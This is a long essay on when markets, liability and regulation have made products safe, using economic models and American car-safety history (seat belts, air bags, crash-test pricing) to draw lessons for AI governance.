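# When markets made products safe and when it took regulation: the record of six industries and what it implies for AI

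## Markets, liability and regulation as sources of safety

Firms supply some safety because buyers, investors or business partners reward it (market-driven safety), and some because a public authority requires it and can punish its absence (regulation-driven safety). The two are hard to tell apart in practice, but the difference matters for policy. A safety law adds little besides paperwork when buyers already push firms to take every precaution worth its cost, but without that pressure, people get hurt if there is no law.

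Optimists about artificial intelligence hold that companies will make it safe because customers will not pay for systems that fail or do damage, which leaves government mainly to fill the gaps in what competition achieves. A Knight First Amendment Institute essay that treats AI as a "normal technology" makes a careful version of this claim. It expects market forces to be the main means of keeping AI under human control, but concedes that races to the bottom on safety have been common, and lists steamboats, mining, meatpacking and early aviation among the examples. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) is less hopeful, and argues that competition may push AI companies to cut safety work so they can release sooner. People on both sides appeal to the record of other industries. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues,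 2026) does too, pointing out that AI systems get less outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food.

### Where the pressure comes from

The most familiar source of safety is buyers, who abandon products they think are dangerous. In 1982 seven people died after taking contaminated Tylenol capsules, and the painkiller's market share fell from 35% to 5%. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) collects many such cases. Odwalla's juice sales dropped by 90% in 1996, after an outbreak of E. coli killed one customer and made sixty others ill. Audi sold 74,000 cars in the United States in 1985 but about 23,000 three years later, following reports that the cars accelerated by themselves. These large losses did not always fall on companies that were at fault, because buyers act on what they believe about a product, whether or not it is true. Someone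 had put cyanide in the Tylenol capsules after they left the factory, and a US government study of the Audis attributed the acceleration to driver error.

Buyers also reward products they believe are safer. Cirrus Design became the best-selling maker of four-seat, single-engine aircraft in good part because it fitted a parachute that lowers the whole plane to the ground. Bottled water sells for far more than tap water, and many of its buyers think, perhaps wrongly, that it is purer. Some firms, however, prefer not to mention safety. *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) recounts how airlines dropped safety from their advertising because the word made people think of crashes. Investors add to the pressure from buyers, since shareholders who expect a recall to reduce sales will sell their shares before the sales figures are in.

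Liability is the duty, enforced by the courts, to pay for harm after it happens. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a shield that stops a lawnmower from throwing stones. A manufacturer that expects to lose a lawsuit over a blinded customer has a reason to fit the shield, even if buyers don't see the point of it and regulators have never thought of it. They add that a court may overlook the shield too, for the same lack of information. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) names four factors that determine whether liability or regulation is the better tool: whether firms or officials know more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for all the harm it might do, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. For example, liability does little to deter a small firm that could cause a very large accident, because the firm could not pay the judgment.

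In principle, public regulation acts before harm occurs. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission, for example, sets standards for baby cribs and can order a recall of cribs that fail them. Such safety regulation governs how safe a product or an operation must be, while economic regulation governs prices, routes and who may enter a market. The two often apply to the same industry, and people confuse them. When Congress deregulated the American airlines in 1978, it gave up federal control of fares and routes, but the Federal Aviation Administration continued to certify aircraft and license pilots.

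Firms also impose standards and inspections on one another without a government order, which is called industry self-regulation. For example, although no federal statute requires it, Visa, Mastercard and the other card networks make every shop that takes cards follow a common standard for protecting card numbers, and the largest merchants must pass a yearly assessment.

In most industries several of these pressures act together. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, concludes that using both liability and regulation is generally better than relying on either, because regulators do not know enough to set every rule correctly and liability loses force when victims do not sue or firms cannot pay. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that drug companies, which also gain from being first to market, do not race to the bottom on safety because regulation,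 self-regulation, lawsuits and buyers have together raised the lowest level of safety at which a firm can profit.

### Information gaps and external harm

Market pressure fails in two well-understood ways. One is the information gap, in which the seller knows more than the buyer about how dangerous a product is, or neither knows. Suppose a guard for a chainsaw costs $25 and saves the average owner $100 in injuries. If buyers know this, they will pay the extra $25, and Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the manufacturer will fit the guard without a law or lawsuit. If buyers do not know, the guard only makes the saw $25 more expensive than its rival.

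The size of the gap depends on the kind of harm. Buyers could respond easily to the Tylenol and Odwalla cases because the victims fell ill at once and reporters could name the product. The response is weaker when injuries are small or rare, appear years after use, cannot be traced to one product, or are hidden by the firm. It is stronger when a product sells in large numbers, because newspapers and officials take much more interest in a popular car than in a space heater from a local workshop.

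External harm is harm to people who are neither buyer nor seller. Askell and colleagues give the example of the 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault. The fault endangered not only the people in the car, who had chosen it or whose families had, but also pedestrians and other drivers, who had no say in the choice. Even a buyer who knew everything about the brakes would have no selfish reason to pay extra to protect pedestrians. Many products, like cars, can harm both customers and outsiders. In other cases the victims are not customers at all, such as fishermen who lose their catch to an oil spill or householders beside a chemical plant that explodes. They cannot respond by buying from another company, so Polinsky and Shavell, who are sceptical of lawsuits by customers, think the case for liability is much stronger here.

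### Why an unaided market is hard to observe

The effect of markets alone on safety is hard to measure, because hardly any modern industry has operated without courts, insurers or regulators. Cars perhaps come closest, since American firms sold them for about seventy years before any federal safety standard applied. But during those years insurers priced the risk of accidents, state legislatures wrote rules on brakes and lights, and in 1916 New York's highest court held Buick liable to a driver hurt when a wooden wheel collapsed.

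A law can also change what firms do before it takes effect. A manufacturer that expects legislation may improve its product early, either to head off the rule or to be ready for it, and the improvement then looks voluntary. Electronic stability control, which helps drivers avoid skids and rollovers, is an example. Many new American cars had it by early 2009, and Polinsky and Shavell attribute this partly to consumer demand. But regulators had already ordered that all new vehicles have it by 2012, so it is unclear from sales figures how many carmakers were responding to customers and how many were preparing for the deadline.

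The Ford Pinto presents the same difficulty after the fact. Ford redesigned the car's fuel tank once explosions in collisions had become national news. Customers were reading the stories, injured people were suing, and the federal safety agency had opened an investigation and in 1977 brought in a stricter standard. John Graham, whose work Polinsky and Shavell summarise, studied this and four other vehicle hazards. He concluded that firms had responded mainly to worries about reputation and to regulators. Liability was not necessary for the improvement in any of the five cases, though in some it may have been enough to produce it or bring it forward. Lawsuits also generate publicity that frightens buyers, so they may have caused some of the reputational damage. Buyers also get some of their information from government, through official crash tests and recall notices, so market pressure based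 on that information depends partly on government too.

The surge in American product lawsuits in the 1970s and 1980s offers an imperfect way to isolate the effect of liability on safety. Makers of small aircraft paid $24 million to fight and settle claims in 1976 and $210 million in 1986. The rate of fatal accidents had been falling for years, but it fell more slowly as these costs rose. Suits over the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from about two a year to 217, and the vaccine did not change. Polinsky and Shavell infer that liability adds little safety to widely sold products when buyers and regulators are already pressing for it. The inference is reasonable but not secure, because regulation and other causes of accidents may have been changing in the same years. Daniel Kessler and Daniel Rubinfeld, whom Polinsky and Shavell quote, call some of this work "only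 suggestive" for that reason. Firms also faced lawsuits before the surge, though fewer and weaker ones, so the studies measure at most the effect of additional liability.

A further complication is that safety laws tend to follow disasters. The classic treatment is Campbell and Ross's *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding*. In 1955 road accidents killed 324 people in Connecticut, a record for the decade. On 23 December the governor, Abraham Ribicoff, announced that every driver convicted of speeding would lose his licence for thirty days on a first offence, sixty on a second and indefinitely on a third. Suspensions for speeding rose from 231 in the first half of 1955 to 5,398 in the first half of 1956. Deaths fell 12.3% in 1956, to 284, and Ribicoff declared the programme worthwhile.

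Campbell and Ross set out six other things that can produce a fall of this kind, and most of them apply to any safety law:

- Some other event, such as a dry winter, may have made the roads safer that year.
- Deaths per mile were already on a long decline, probably because of better roads and medical care.
- Publicity about the bad year may itself have made drivers careful.
- Officials may have changed how they count. Recorded suicides in Prussia jumped by 20% between 1882 and 1883, when the national civil service took over the records from local police.
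- The numbers move about from year to year for no particular reason.
- Extreme years tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, an effect that statisticians call regression to the mean.

The last two are the most serious in Connecticut. The rise in deaths from 1954 to 1955 was more than twice the fall that followed the crackdown, and deaths had fallen almost as much in 1952 and 1954 without one. Ribicoff acted because 1955 was so bad, but a bad year is partly bad luck, so 1956 would probably have been better whatever he did. The policy may still have helped, since deaths kept falling in the following years, whereas before 1955 they had if anything been rising. But crediting a rule with saving lives requires an estimate of the counterfactual trend, meaning how the accident rate would have changed without the rule, and comparing the year before with the year after does not provide one.

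Researchers have therefore used several methods. Some measure what buyers pay for a safer car, or how far an airline's shares fall after a crash. These measurements show whether the market rewards safety, but not whether firms respond to the reward. Others estimate counterfactual trends, or study industries where the government changed the economic rules but not the safety rules. Case histories can show what managers and legislators feared, but they rest on a few episodes.

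### The six industries

In the six industries compared here, most of the main American safety laws came after a disaster or a scandal.

| Industry | Main US safety laws | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act (1966) | Ralph Nader's 1965 book on dangerous car designs, and Senate hearings |
| Aviation | Air Commerce Act (1926); Federal Aviation Act (1958) | Frequent crashes in the early 1920s; a mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956 that killed 128 people |
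| Medicines | Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (1938); Kefauver-Harris Amendments (1962) | About 100 deaths from a poisonous liquid medicine in 1937; birth defects from thalidomide, mostly abroad |
| Tobacco | Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act (1965); Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act (2009) | The Surgeon General's report of 1964 on smoking and health; a 2006 court ruling that cigarette makers had deceived the public |
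| Nuclear power | Atomic Energy Act (1954); Energy Reorganization Act (1974) | The decision to open atomic energy to private firms; criticism that one agency both promoted and policed reactors |
| Banking | Banking Act (1933); Dodd-Frank Act (2010) | Thousands of bank failures from 1930 to 1933; the financial crisis of 2007–2009 |

Nuclear power is the exception. Congress wrote the law before any commercial reactor was running, so the American industry has never had an unregulated period.

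The six industries make a useful comparison because they differ in the conditions on which market pressure depends. An air crash is public within hours and everybody knows whose aircraft it was, whereas a cigarette takes decades to kill, which leaves room for argument about the cause. Neither patients nor their doctors could judge a new drug by looking at it. A bank's large creditors are professionals who study risk, but a failing bank can cause the failure of others that never dealt with it. A reactor accident largely harms people who live nearby. All six industries also have long records that include changes in the rules. They are not a fair sample, though, because all of them ended up heavily regulated. The omission of trades that stayed tolerably safe without a special law probably makes markets look somewhat worse than they are.

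Most of the evidence is American, which may bias the comparison in the other direction. Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, a reply to Polinsky and Shavell, observe that the law of civil wrongs has played a larger part in the United States than in other industrialised countries since the Second World War. An American firm that takes a precaution no regulator asked for may be trying to satisfy its customers or to avoid being sued by them.

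## Economic theory of when a market supplies safe products

### Buyers who know the risk

The economic case for leaving safety to the market assumes that buyers know how dangerous each product is. In *The Economics of Product Safety*, Oi (1973) assumed that such buyers compare products by their full price, which is the purchase price plus the average cost of injuries to an owner. A $100 ladder with an average injury cost of $30 has a full price of $130, so it will lose customers to a $115 ladder with an average injury cost of $5, which has a full price of $120.

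The same reasoning applies to a risk of death, as long as buyers can put a money value on a small change in it. Suppose a car costs $25,000 to make and one kind of crash kills 1 owner in 10,000 over the car's life. A $300 safety feature would halve that risk, a cut of 1 in 20,000. Suppose also that buyers value safety at $10 million per "statistical life", meaning that 20,000 buyers would together pay $10 million, or $500 each, for a change that saves one of them on average. The full price is then $26,000 without the feature ($25,000 plus $1,000 of expected harm) and $25,800 with it ($25,300 plus $500). Each buyer is $200 better off with the feature, so a manufacturer that leaves it out will lose sales to one that includes it.

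Informed buyers also turn down some precautions. If a second feature cost $300 and cut the risk by only 1 in 100,000, it would be worth $100 to them, and they would refuse it. A few people would die in crashes that the feature could have prevented. Economists still call this outcome efficient, because buyers get more from spending the $300 on something else.

Let *c* be the basic cost of making the product, *x* the spending on care per product, *p(x)* the chance of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *h* the harm an accident does. The full price is *c + x + p(x)h*, and competition for informed buyers pushes firms to choose the *x* that minimizes it. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, shows that firms choose this level of care whether or not the law makes them liable. Firms that are liable add the expected damages to the price, while buyers who must bear the injuries themselves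 allow for the expected harm when comparing prices.

Oi went further and argued that making producers liable could increase the output of riskier goods. One way this could happen is that a buyer who expects full compensation no longer has a reason to pay extra for the safer version. Victor Goldberg (1974), in *The Economics of Product Safety and Imperfect Information*, objected that safety is only a problem when buyers are badly informed, so a model of well-informed buyers is a poor guide to policy. Oi (1974), in a rejoinder called *The Economics of Product Safety*, replied that policy should still aim for the lowest total of accident costs and prevention costs. That is a sensible standard for judging results, but Goldberg's objection stands, because a proof that informed buyers need no protection doesn't show how well informed buyers are.

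### Risks that buyers cannot see

Suppose buyers cannot tell whether a particular car has the $300 feature. A maker that fits it must charge $25,300 for a car that looks the same as a rival's at $25,000. Shavell analyses a case like this, in which buyers know the average risk of the products on sale but not the risk of any one firm's. No firm can charge more for taking care, so no firm spends anything on it. Buyers know the products are dangerous and buy fewer of them, but no firm sells the safer version they would have preferred.

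*The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), by George Akerlof, gave the classic account of hidden quality, using the example of used cars. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones offer a price that suits the average car. Owners of good cars will not sell at that price, so they withdraw, the average gets worse, and buyers offer still less. Makers of new cars would face a similar problem if buyers could not tell which cars had a safety feature. Suppose the feature costs $300 to fit, and buyers would pay $500 extra for a car they knew had it. If buyers knew only that half of the makers fitted it, they would pay $250 extra for any car, and the makers who fitted it would lose $50 on each one. If four makers in five fitted it, buyers would pay $400 extra, but any maker could leave it out, save $300 and still collect the $400.

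How long the problem lasts depends on when buyers find out the truth about a product. Phillip Nelson, in *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970), distinguished search goods, such as a dress, which people can judge before they buy, from experience goods, such as tinned tuna, which they can judge only by using them. Michael Darby and Edi Karni, in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), added credence goods, which buyers cannot readily judge even after using them. For example, a patient who has had an appendix removed feels much the same whether or not it was diseased.

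For a single driver, the $300 feature is a credence good. Of every 20,000 owners who go without it, one would die as a result and the rest would never notice the difference. Somebody who collects accident records for the whole model can learn more, but only if there are enough cars. Among 100,000 cars, about ten owners would die in this kind of crash without the feature and five with it. Two equally safe models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time by chance alone. Among a million cars, the figures would be about 100 and 50, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. This is another reason, besides the attention of newspapers and officials, to expect market pressure to work better for products that sell in large numbers.

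Akerlof mentioned guarantees, brand names and licensing as ways to deal with quality that buyers can't observe. Guarantees work well enough for a washing machine that may break down, but less well for safety, partly because a warranty can't compensate owners for their own deaths. Shavell points out that buyers who underestimate a risk will tend not to want a warranty against it, because it raises the price and seems to them to cover very little.

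### Risks that buyers misjudge or do not bear

Buyers may also know about a danger but misjudge its size, a problem that Michael Spence analysed in *Consumer Misperceptions, Product Failure and Producer Liability* (1977). If drivers think the feature does half as much good as it does, they will value it at $250 and refuse to pay $300. If they exaggerate the danger, they will pay for protection that is not worth its cost. Surveys that Polinsky and Shavell cite found errors in both directions. People overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. They also overestimated the danger of vaccinations and underestimated that of X-rays, but were about right on household appliances.

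Misjudgement also affects how much people buy. In one of Polinsky and Shavell's examples, a widget costs $10 to make and causes its owner $1 of harm on average, so only someone who values it at more than $11 should buy it. A customer who values it at $10.85 and guesses the harm at 75 cents will buy it and end up 15 cents worse off. If the manufacturer has to pay for all the harm, the price rises to $11 and the customer makes the right choice without knowing the risk. The example leaves out legal costs, which would push the price too high. A negligence rule does not have this effect. A firm that took enough care owes nothing under it, so the firm's price does not reflect the danger that remains.

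Markets can also undersupply safety when a product harms people other than its buyer. Suppose the $300 feature is a braking system and half the people it saves are pedestrians. The driver's own risk falls by 1 in 40,000, which is worth $250, so the driver will not buy it even though its total benefit is still $500. Better information does not help, and it would make drivers less willing to pay if they had assumed the whole benefit was theirs. Making the manufacturer liable to strangers can solve this problem. If it had to pay damages for the pedestrians' deaths, the brakes would save it $250 per car and the buyer would pay another $250 for them, which together more than cover the cost.

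### How large a reputation premium has to be

Many firms sell good products even when buyers cannot check the quality, and the usual explanation is reputation. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler, in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), and Carl Shapiro, in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983), worked out what would keep a firm honest if no court could punish it. They concluded that customers must pay a trusted firm more than its costs. This gives the firm a reputation premium, an extra profit it would lose if customers found that it had lowered quality.

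A simple model gives the size of premium required. Let *m* be the premium per year, *s* the yearly saving from cutting corners and *r* the interest rate at which the firm discounts future profits. An honest firm earns *m* every year for ever, which is worth *m/r* today. A dishonest one earns *m + s* for *T* years, until customers find out, and nothing afterwards. Its profits are worth

(*m + s*) × (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*T*) / *r*

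Honesty pays if *m/r* is at least this large, which simplifies to

*m* ≥ *s* × ((1 + *r*)^*T* − 1)

The table gives the smallest premium that keeps the firm honest, as a multiple of what it would save by cheating.

| Years until discovery | *r* = 5% | *r* = 10% | *r* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05*s* | 0.10*s* | 0.20*s* |
| 5 | 0.28*s* | 0.61*s* | 1.49*s* |
| 10 | 0.63*s* | 1.59*s* | 5.19*s* |
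| 20 | 1.65*s* | 5.73*s* | 37.3*s* |

At 10% interest, a carmaker that could save $300 a car by secretly skimping on safety would need a premium of $30 a car to stay honest if customers found out within a year. If they took twenty years, roughly as long as with cigarettes, the premium would have to be about $1,720. A firm that is short of cash would need an even larger premium because it discounts the future heavily, and managers who expect to leave in five years may not care what customers discover in twenty.

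The model assumes that discovery comes on a fixed date. If customers instead have a probability *q* of finding out in any given year, the condition becomes *m* ≥ *rs/q*. With a one-in-twenty chance each year and 10% interest, the premium need only be 2*s*, although discovery still takes twenty years on average. The premium can be this low mainly because exposure might come early, so a firm has more to fear from a journalist or inspector who might expose it at any time than from certain exposure two decades away.

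The other assumption, that a firm loses everything once customers find out, can fail because customers may come back. Tylenol's market share had recovered from 5% to 24% by the end of 1982, after its maker introduced tamper-resistant packaging and gave out coupons for free Tylenol. Customers had good reason to forgive the company because it had done nothing wrong, but a firm that is at fault may also hope to keep some of its customers. If discovery costs a firm only half its premium, the premium has to be twice as large to keep it honest.

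The theory is hard to reconcile with the claim that competition makes products safe. Price competition pushes *m* towards zero, and at zero a firm that cares only about profit will always cut corners on safety that customers cannot see. Klein and Leffler argued that firms compete instead by spending on advertising and other investments that lose their value if the brand is ruined. In Shapiro's model, new firms sell good products at a loss until buyers trust them, and the premium they charge later repays the loss. In both accounts, trusted firms must be able to charge more than their running costs without newcomers immediately taking their customers.

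Askell and colleagues argue that careful AI development takes time as well as money, so if the first company to release a system gains a lasting advantage, delay adds to what a company gives up by being careful. In the model, this makes *s* larger. They acknowledge that the advantage may not exist, since later entrants can learn from the first company's research and mistakes.

### Choosing between courts and regulators

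When reputation is too weak to keep products safe, governments can make firms pay for harm afterwards or set rules beforehand. Which works better depends on four factors Shavell identified.

Liability has an advantage over regulation when firms know more than officials about how to prevent harm. Strict liability makes a firm pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was. A court then needs only to measure the harm, and the firm can look for the cheapest way to prevent it. A regulator has to know what each precaution costs and how well it works, and so does a court applying a negligence rule, because it must decide how much care would have been enough.

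The firm's ability to pay matters because nobody can lose more than they own. Suppose a firm with $1 million in assets runs a plant where an accident would do $100 million of damage. By spending $100,000 a year, it could cut the yearly chance of an accident from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. This would save the neighbours an average of $500,000 a year but the firm only $5,000, so the firm does not spend the money. It is also unlikely to buy full insurance. In an example of Shavell's, a person with $10,000 who buys $100,000 of cover pays premiums on $90,000 of losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

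Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and Shavell reviews several remedies. The law can require firms to hold a minimum amount of capital, although this keeps out some small firms whose work is worth the risk. It can require firms to insure, which helps if insurers can observe how careful each firm is and set premiums to match, but makes firms more careless if insurers cannot. It can also tax the risk. A firm with $100,000 could not pay for a $1 million pollution accident, but if the chance of one is 1%, it could pay a $10,000 tax equal to the expected harm. To set the tax, someone must estimate that chance in advance. Shavell also lists direct regulation and the threat of prison.

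Liability has no effect if victims do not sue. For example, an accident might do $100 of harm and be certain to happen unless the injurer spends $1 on care, which would cut the chance to 1%. If a lawsuit costs the victim $200, no victim will sue, the injurer will not spend the dollar, and society loses $100 each time. If victims were certain to sue, the injurer would spend the dollar, and care, harm and lawsuits would together cost an average of $4. People may also fail to sue because they do not know what injured them, or because the firm has closed by the time they fall ill.

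Courts incur costs only after someone is hurt, while a regulator must pay to supervise careful and careless firms alike. Shavell concludes that liability suits the ordinary accidents that courts usually handle, and that serious hazards to health and the environment call for regulation. He thinks existing practice broadly follows this division.

### The dispute over product liability

To support their view that liability adds little to the safety of widely sold products, Polinsky and Shavell cite George Priest as well as the studies of aircraft, cars and vaccines. Priest found that the surge in product lawsuits had no discernible effect on accident rates, but his figures included many accidents that had nothing to do with defective products, so he could have missed a modest benefit. Randy Nelson and James Drews concluded that liability actually raised the accident rate of small aircraft, because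 it depressed sales of new planes and people kept flying older, more dangerous ones. Polinsky and Shavell also estimate that getting a dollar to a victim through the liability system costs about a dollar in legal and administrative expenses.

Goldberg and Zipursky reply that this holds liability to a stricter standard of proof than it does markets or regulators. The evidence for market pressure consists largely of cases in which sales fell after people were hurt, which may be too late. Firestone tyres probably caused several hundred deaths over several years before their recall. Goldberg and Zipursky also doubt that markets, regulation and liability work separately. Reporters and regulators sometimes learn of a danger only because somebody has sued, so without lawsuits, market pressure and regulation might weaken too. They consider aircraft a poor test, because much of what keeps a plane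 safe is also needed for it to fly, and manufacturers would take care over that anyway. They also cite George Eads and Peter Reuter, who interviewed executives of large firms and found that liability influenced product design more than regulation or reputation did, though it often gave designers no clear direction.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, answer that they never proposed to abolish liability for all widely sold products, and that their critics cite no study in which liability reduced accident rates. They had left interview studies out of their survey because executives' accounts of their decisions don't measure accidents. They concede that liability would contribute more to safety if there were no regulation. For a new industry without a regulator, this concession is the most important part of the exchange. Their case depends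 on buyers and officials already doing much to keep products safe, and a few rough studies of closely watched industries are weak evidence about products that get little scrutiny.

### How regulation fails

Critics of regulation argue that officials go wrong as predictably as markets do. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) holds that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A few firms with a lot at stake will organise and lobby, while millions of customers who each lose a little will not. The result, known as capture, can be an agency that is lenient with the firms it supervises, or rules so expensive that small rivals cannot enter the market. Stigler's examples mostly concerned prices and entry, so his theory applies more directly to economic regulation than to safety regulation.

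A simpler problem is that regulators can misjudge a risk. Suppose a regulator requires the $300 feature, believing it cuts the risk of death by 1 in 20,000, when the true figure is 1 in 100,000. Every buyer must then spend $300 on something worth $100, at a cost of $30 million for each life saved. Buyers can make the same mistake, but some will get it right, whereas a rule binds everyone until officials change it. Regulators may also have trouble setting the right penalty. Goldberg and Zipursky note that fines tend to have little relation to the harm a violation causes, while court awards, at least in principle, match it.

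Officials may also be too cautious. They can expect hearings and bad press if they approve a product that kills people, but if they delay one that would have saved just as many, the victims will usually never know it could have helped them. Officials who want to avoid blame will therefore tend to demand more proof of safety than the public interest justifies. Capture can have roughly the opposite effect, making an agency too lenient, so the theory of regulatory failure does not by itself predict whether a given agency will be too strict or too lax.

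Polinsky and Shavell accept that regulators have limited knowledge and money and may be captured. They cite Kip Viscusi's finding that accident trends showed no sharp change after Congress created the Consumer Product Safety Commission. But the commission may have achieved little because it was small. Goldberg and Zipursky quote Priest on its "dwindling budget and meager accomplishments". A market failure is therefore a reason to consider regulation, but it does not guarantee that regulation will help.

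### Conditions for market-driven safety

In these models, buyers need a choice of suppliers when they cannot see how safe a product is. If buyers could see the $300 feature, even a monopolist would fit it, because it could charge up to $500 more for the car. When safety is hidden, a firm takes care only because customers would leave if they discovered that it had not. They have no safer supplier to switch to if the firm is a monopolist or if every supplier skips the same precaution.

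Market pressure for safety is strongest under the seven conditions below, which products meet to different degrees. Liability can make up for some unmet conditions, but it too depends on tracing the harm to a firm that can pay.

1. **The harm is visible.** Buyers, or testers and reporters they trust, can see that a product injures people or lacks a precaution.
2. **The harm is prompt.** It appears while the firm's owners and managers still have profits to lose.
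3. **The harm is traceable to the product.** People can tell whose product caused it, which is harder when several firms contributed, as when one company builds a service on another's AI model.
4. **The buyer bears the harm.** Little of it falls on strangers.
5. **The firm knows about the harm.** As Askell and colleagues point out, a company that misjudges the risks of its own product will not supply the safety its customers want.
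6. **The harm is small enough for the firm to pay for.** Once an accident is bad enough to bankrupt the firm, its owners lose no more if the accident is ten times worse.
7. **The buyer has an alternative.** Customers can switch to a safer product or do without.

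## What car buyers paid for safety before and after crash-test ratings

Cars meet several of these conditions. A crash does its harm at once, it is clear which cars were involved, and the people most at risk usually include the owner and the owner's family. But until the US government began publishing crash-test results in 1979, buyers had little way to compare how well different models would protect them.

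### Seat belts and the 1956 Ford

American carmakers used to say that "safety doesn't sell", and they had two main examples. Nash fitted seat belts to 40,000 cars in 1949 and found a year later that owners had used only 1,000 of them. Ford then advertised its 1956 models partly on safety, but dropped the theme within months.

Ronan (1979) describes the Ford campaign in *Seat Belts*, a history written for the US Department of Transportation. Ford had compared 81 crashed cars with belts to 81 similar cars without them, and found about 60% less injury with belts. Every 1956 Ford came with stronger door latches, a steering wheel designed to collapse slowly against the driver's chest, and a mirror that shed less glass. Buyers could add padding for the dashboard and sun visors for $16, or both padding and seat belts for $25. Ford set aside a third of its $21.8 million advertising budget to promote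 these features.

Ford's sales figures do not show whether its 1956 safety advertising attracted buyers. The usual view, given in the catalogue entry for *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"* at The Henry Ford, a museum in Michigan, is that selling safety did not increase sales. Ford sold 25.5% fewer cars in 1956 than in 1955, but the industry as a whole sold 26.6% fewer. Ford's share of new registrations rose slightly, from 27.6% to 28.4%, while that of General Motors (GM) stayed at 50.8%. The rise is hard to interpret because Ford's share had been higher in 1954, Chevrolet had restyled its cars while Ford had barely changed its own, and Ford's new advertisements left safety out from March.

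The options are better evidence, because buyers paid for them separately. Ford reported that buyers ordered padding on 45% of its 1956 cars. In their first years on sale, automatic transmission reached 25%, tinted glass 6% and power steering 4%. The comparison slightly overstates demand for safety, because padding was much cheaper than an automatic transmission. Ford also said that one buyer in seven ordered belts, although Ronan gives another count of 11.2%. Some buyers may have wanted belts but not got them. Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford division, told Congress that his suppliers were used to making 50 buckles a month and could not keep up when Ford asked for 1,000 a day.

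Even so, more than four in five Ford buyers did not buy seat belts, and across the industry only about 5% to 7% of buyers bought them. Being thrown out of the car in a crash more than doubled the risk of serious injury, but many people believed it was safer than staying inside. Buyers who wanted belts could not tell good ones from bad. Consumers Union, which tests products for its members, tried 39 brands early in 1956 and failed 26, including belts that Chevrolet and Pontiac offered as options.

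Ford's campaign pressured its rivals. GM had said it would not offer seat belts, but by late 1955 it was offering them. According to Ralph Nader, GM executives also pressed Ford to stop the campaign because they thought talk of crashes would put people off driving. If so, the industry's largest firm helped end competition over safety, but this account comes from GM's critics.

Ronan calculates that Ford's retreat delayed seat belts by ten years and caused 200,000 deaths. The death toll is almost certainly too high, because it assumes people would have worn the belts. Arnould and Grabowski (1981), in *Auto Safety Regulation*, reported that fewer than 20% of people in cars used seat belts, long after the belts had become standard equipment.

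### General Motors' air bags

An air bag protects people who take no precautions, so it avoids this problem. In 1970 GM told the government it would have air bags in all its cars by 1975. It later planned a million cars with air bags for the 1974 and 1975 model years, cut that to 150,000, and in the end built about 10,000 before it stopped in 1976. (Smith (1977), in *Air Bag Update*, gives 11,000, including fleet cars used in a trial.)

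GM blamed a lack of demand for air bags. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment noted in *Passive Restraint Systems; The Bag and the Belt* (1982) that GM officials had acknowledged that their failure to promote the bags was part of the reason. The bags were also available only on large cars, whose sales had collapsed after the 1973 oil crisis.

GM surveyed 475 people who bought full-size Oldsmobiles in 1975. Albaum (2005), in *Safety Sells*, a history of air-bag regulation, reports that 68% had some awareness of the air-bag option, 11% had considered it and 3% had bought it. More than half thought air bags in all cars would be beneficial, but only 1% had a great deal of interest in buying one at $300, against about a third at $100. GM was using the survey to argue against a government requirement, so it had a reason to emphasise weak demand. It also said it was losing $250 on every system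 it sold, which suggests that the price most buyers would accept was far below the cost of making air bags in small numbers.

Buyers had little evidence by which to judge air bags. GM told regulators in 1975 that its air bags had inflated in only 44 crashes, too few to show whether they could replace shoulder belts. Booz, Allen and Hamilton's *A Retrospective Analysis of the General Motors Air Cushion Restraint System* (1983), based on company documents and interviews with dealers and consumers, concluded that a seller would first have to ease the fears and doubts that led people to dismiss air bags as poor value. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what informed buyers would have paid, though it is better evidence of how hard it is to sell a new safety device before anyone can show that it works.

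### What car prices reveal

Surveys ask people what they would pay. A hedonic estimate tries to work out what they did pay, by comparing the prices of products that differ in many features at once. For cars, the simplest version is

price = *a* − *v* × (risk of death) + (value of size, power, comfort and other features)

The researcher collects prices, death rates and features for many car models, then finds the values of *a*, *v* and each other feature that best fit the prices. If the risk is the chance that someone will be killed in a car over the car's life, *v* is the value of a statistical life.

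Atkinson and Halvorsen (1990), in *The Valuation of Risks to Life*, made the first estimate of the value of a statistical life from car prices. They measured each model's risk by its fatal accidents per vehicle sold and estimated the value at $3.357 million in 1986 dollars, or about $6.7 million in 2010 dollars. Buyers therefore paid about $336 more, in 1986 dollars, for a car that cut the risk of death by 1 in 10,000.

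A car protects its owner for years, however, and people care less about benefits that come later. Mark Dreyfus and Kip Viscusi allowed for this in *Rates of Time Preference and Consumer Valuations of Automobile Safety* (1995), which used a Department of Energy survey of almost 3,000 households. They estimated the value of a life at $2.6 million to $3.7 million and found that buyers discounted future safety and fuel savings by 11% to 17% a year. That range includes the interest rate on car loans in 1988.

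The discount rate makes a large difference to estimates of what buyers pay per life saved. Suppose a device costs $2,000, lasts ten years and prevents 20 deaths a year for every million cars. With no discounting, buyers are paying $10 million per life. If they discount at 11% a year, the later years count for less, and they are paying about $17 million.

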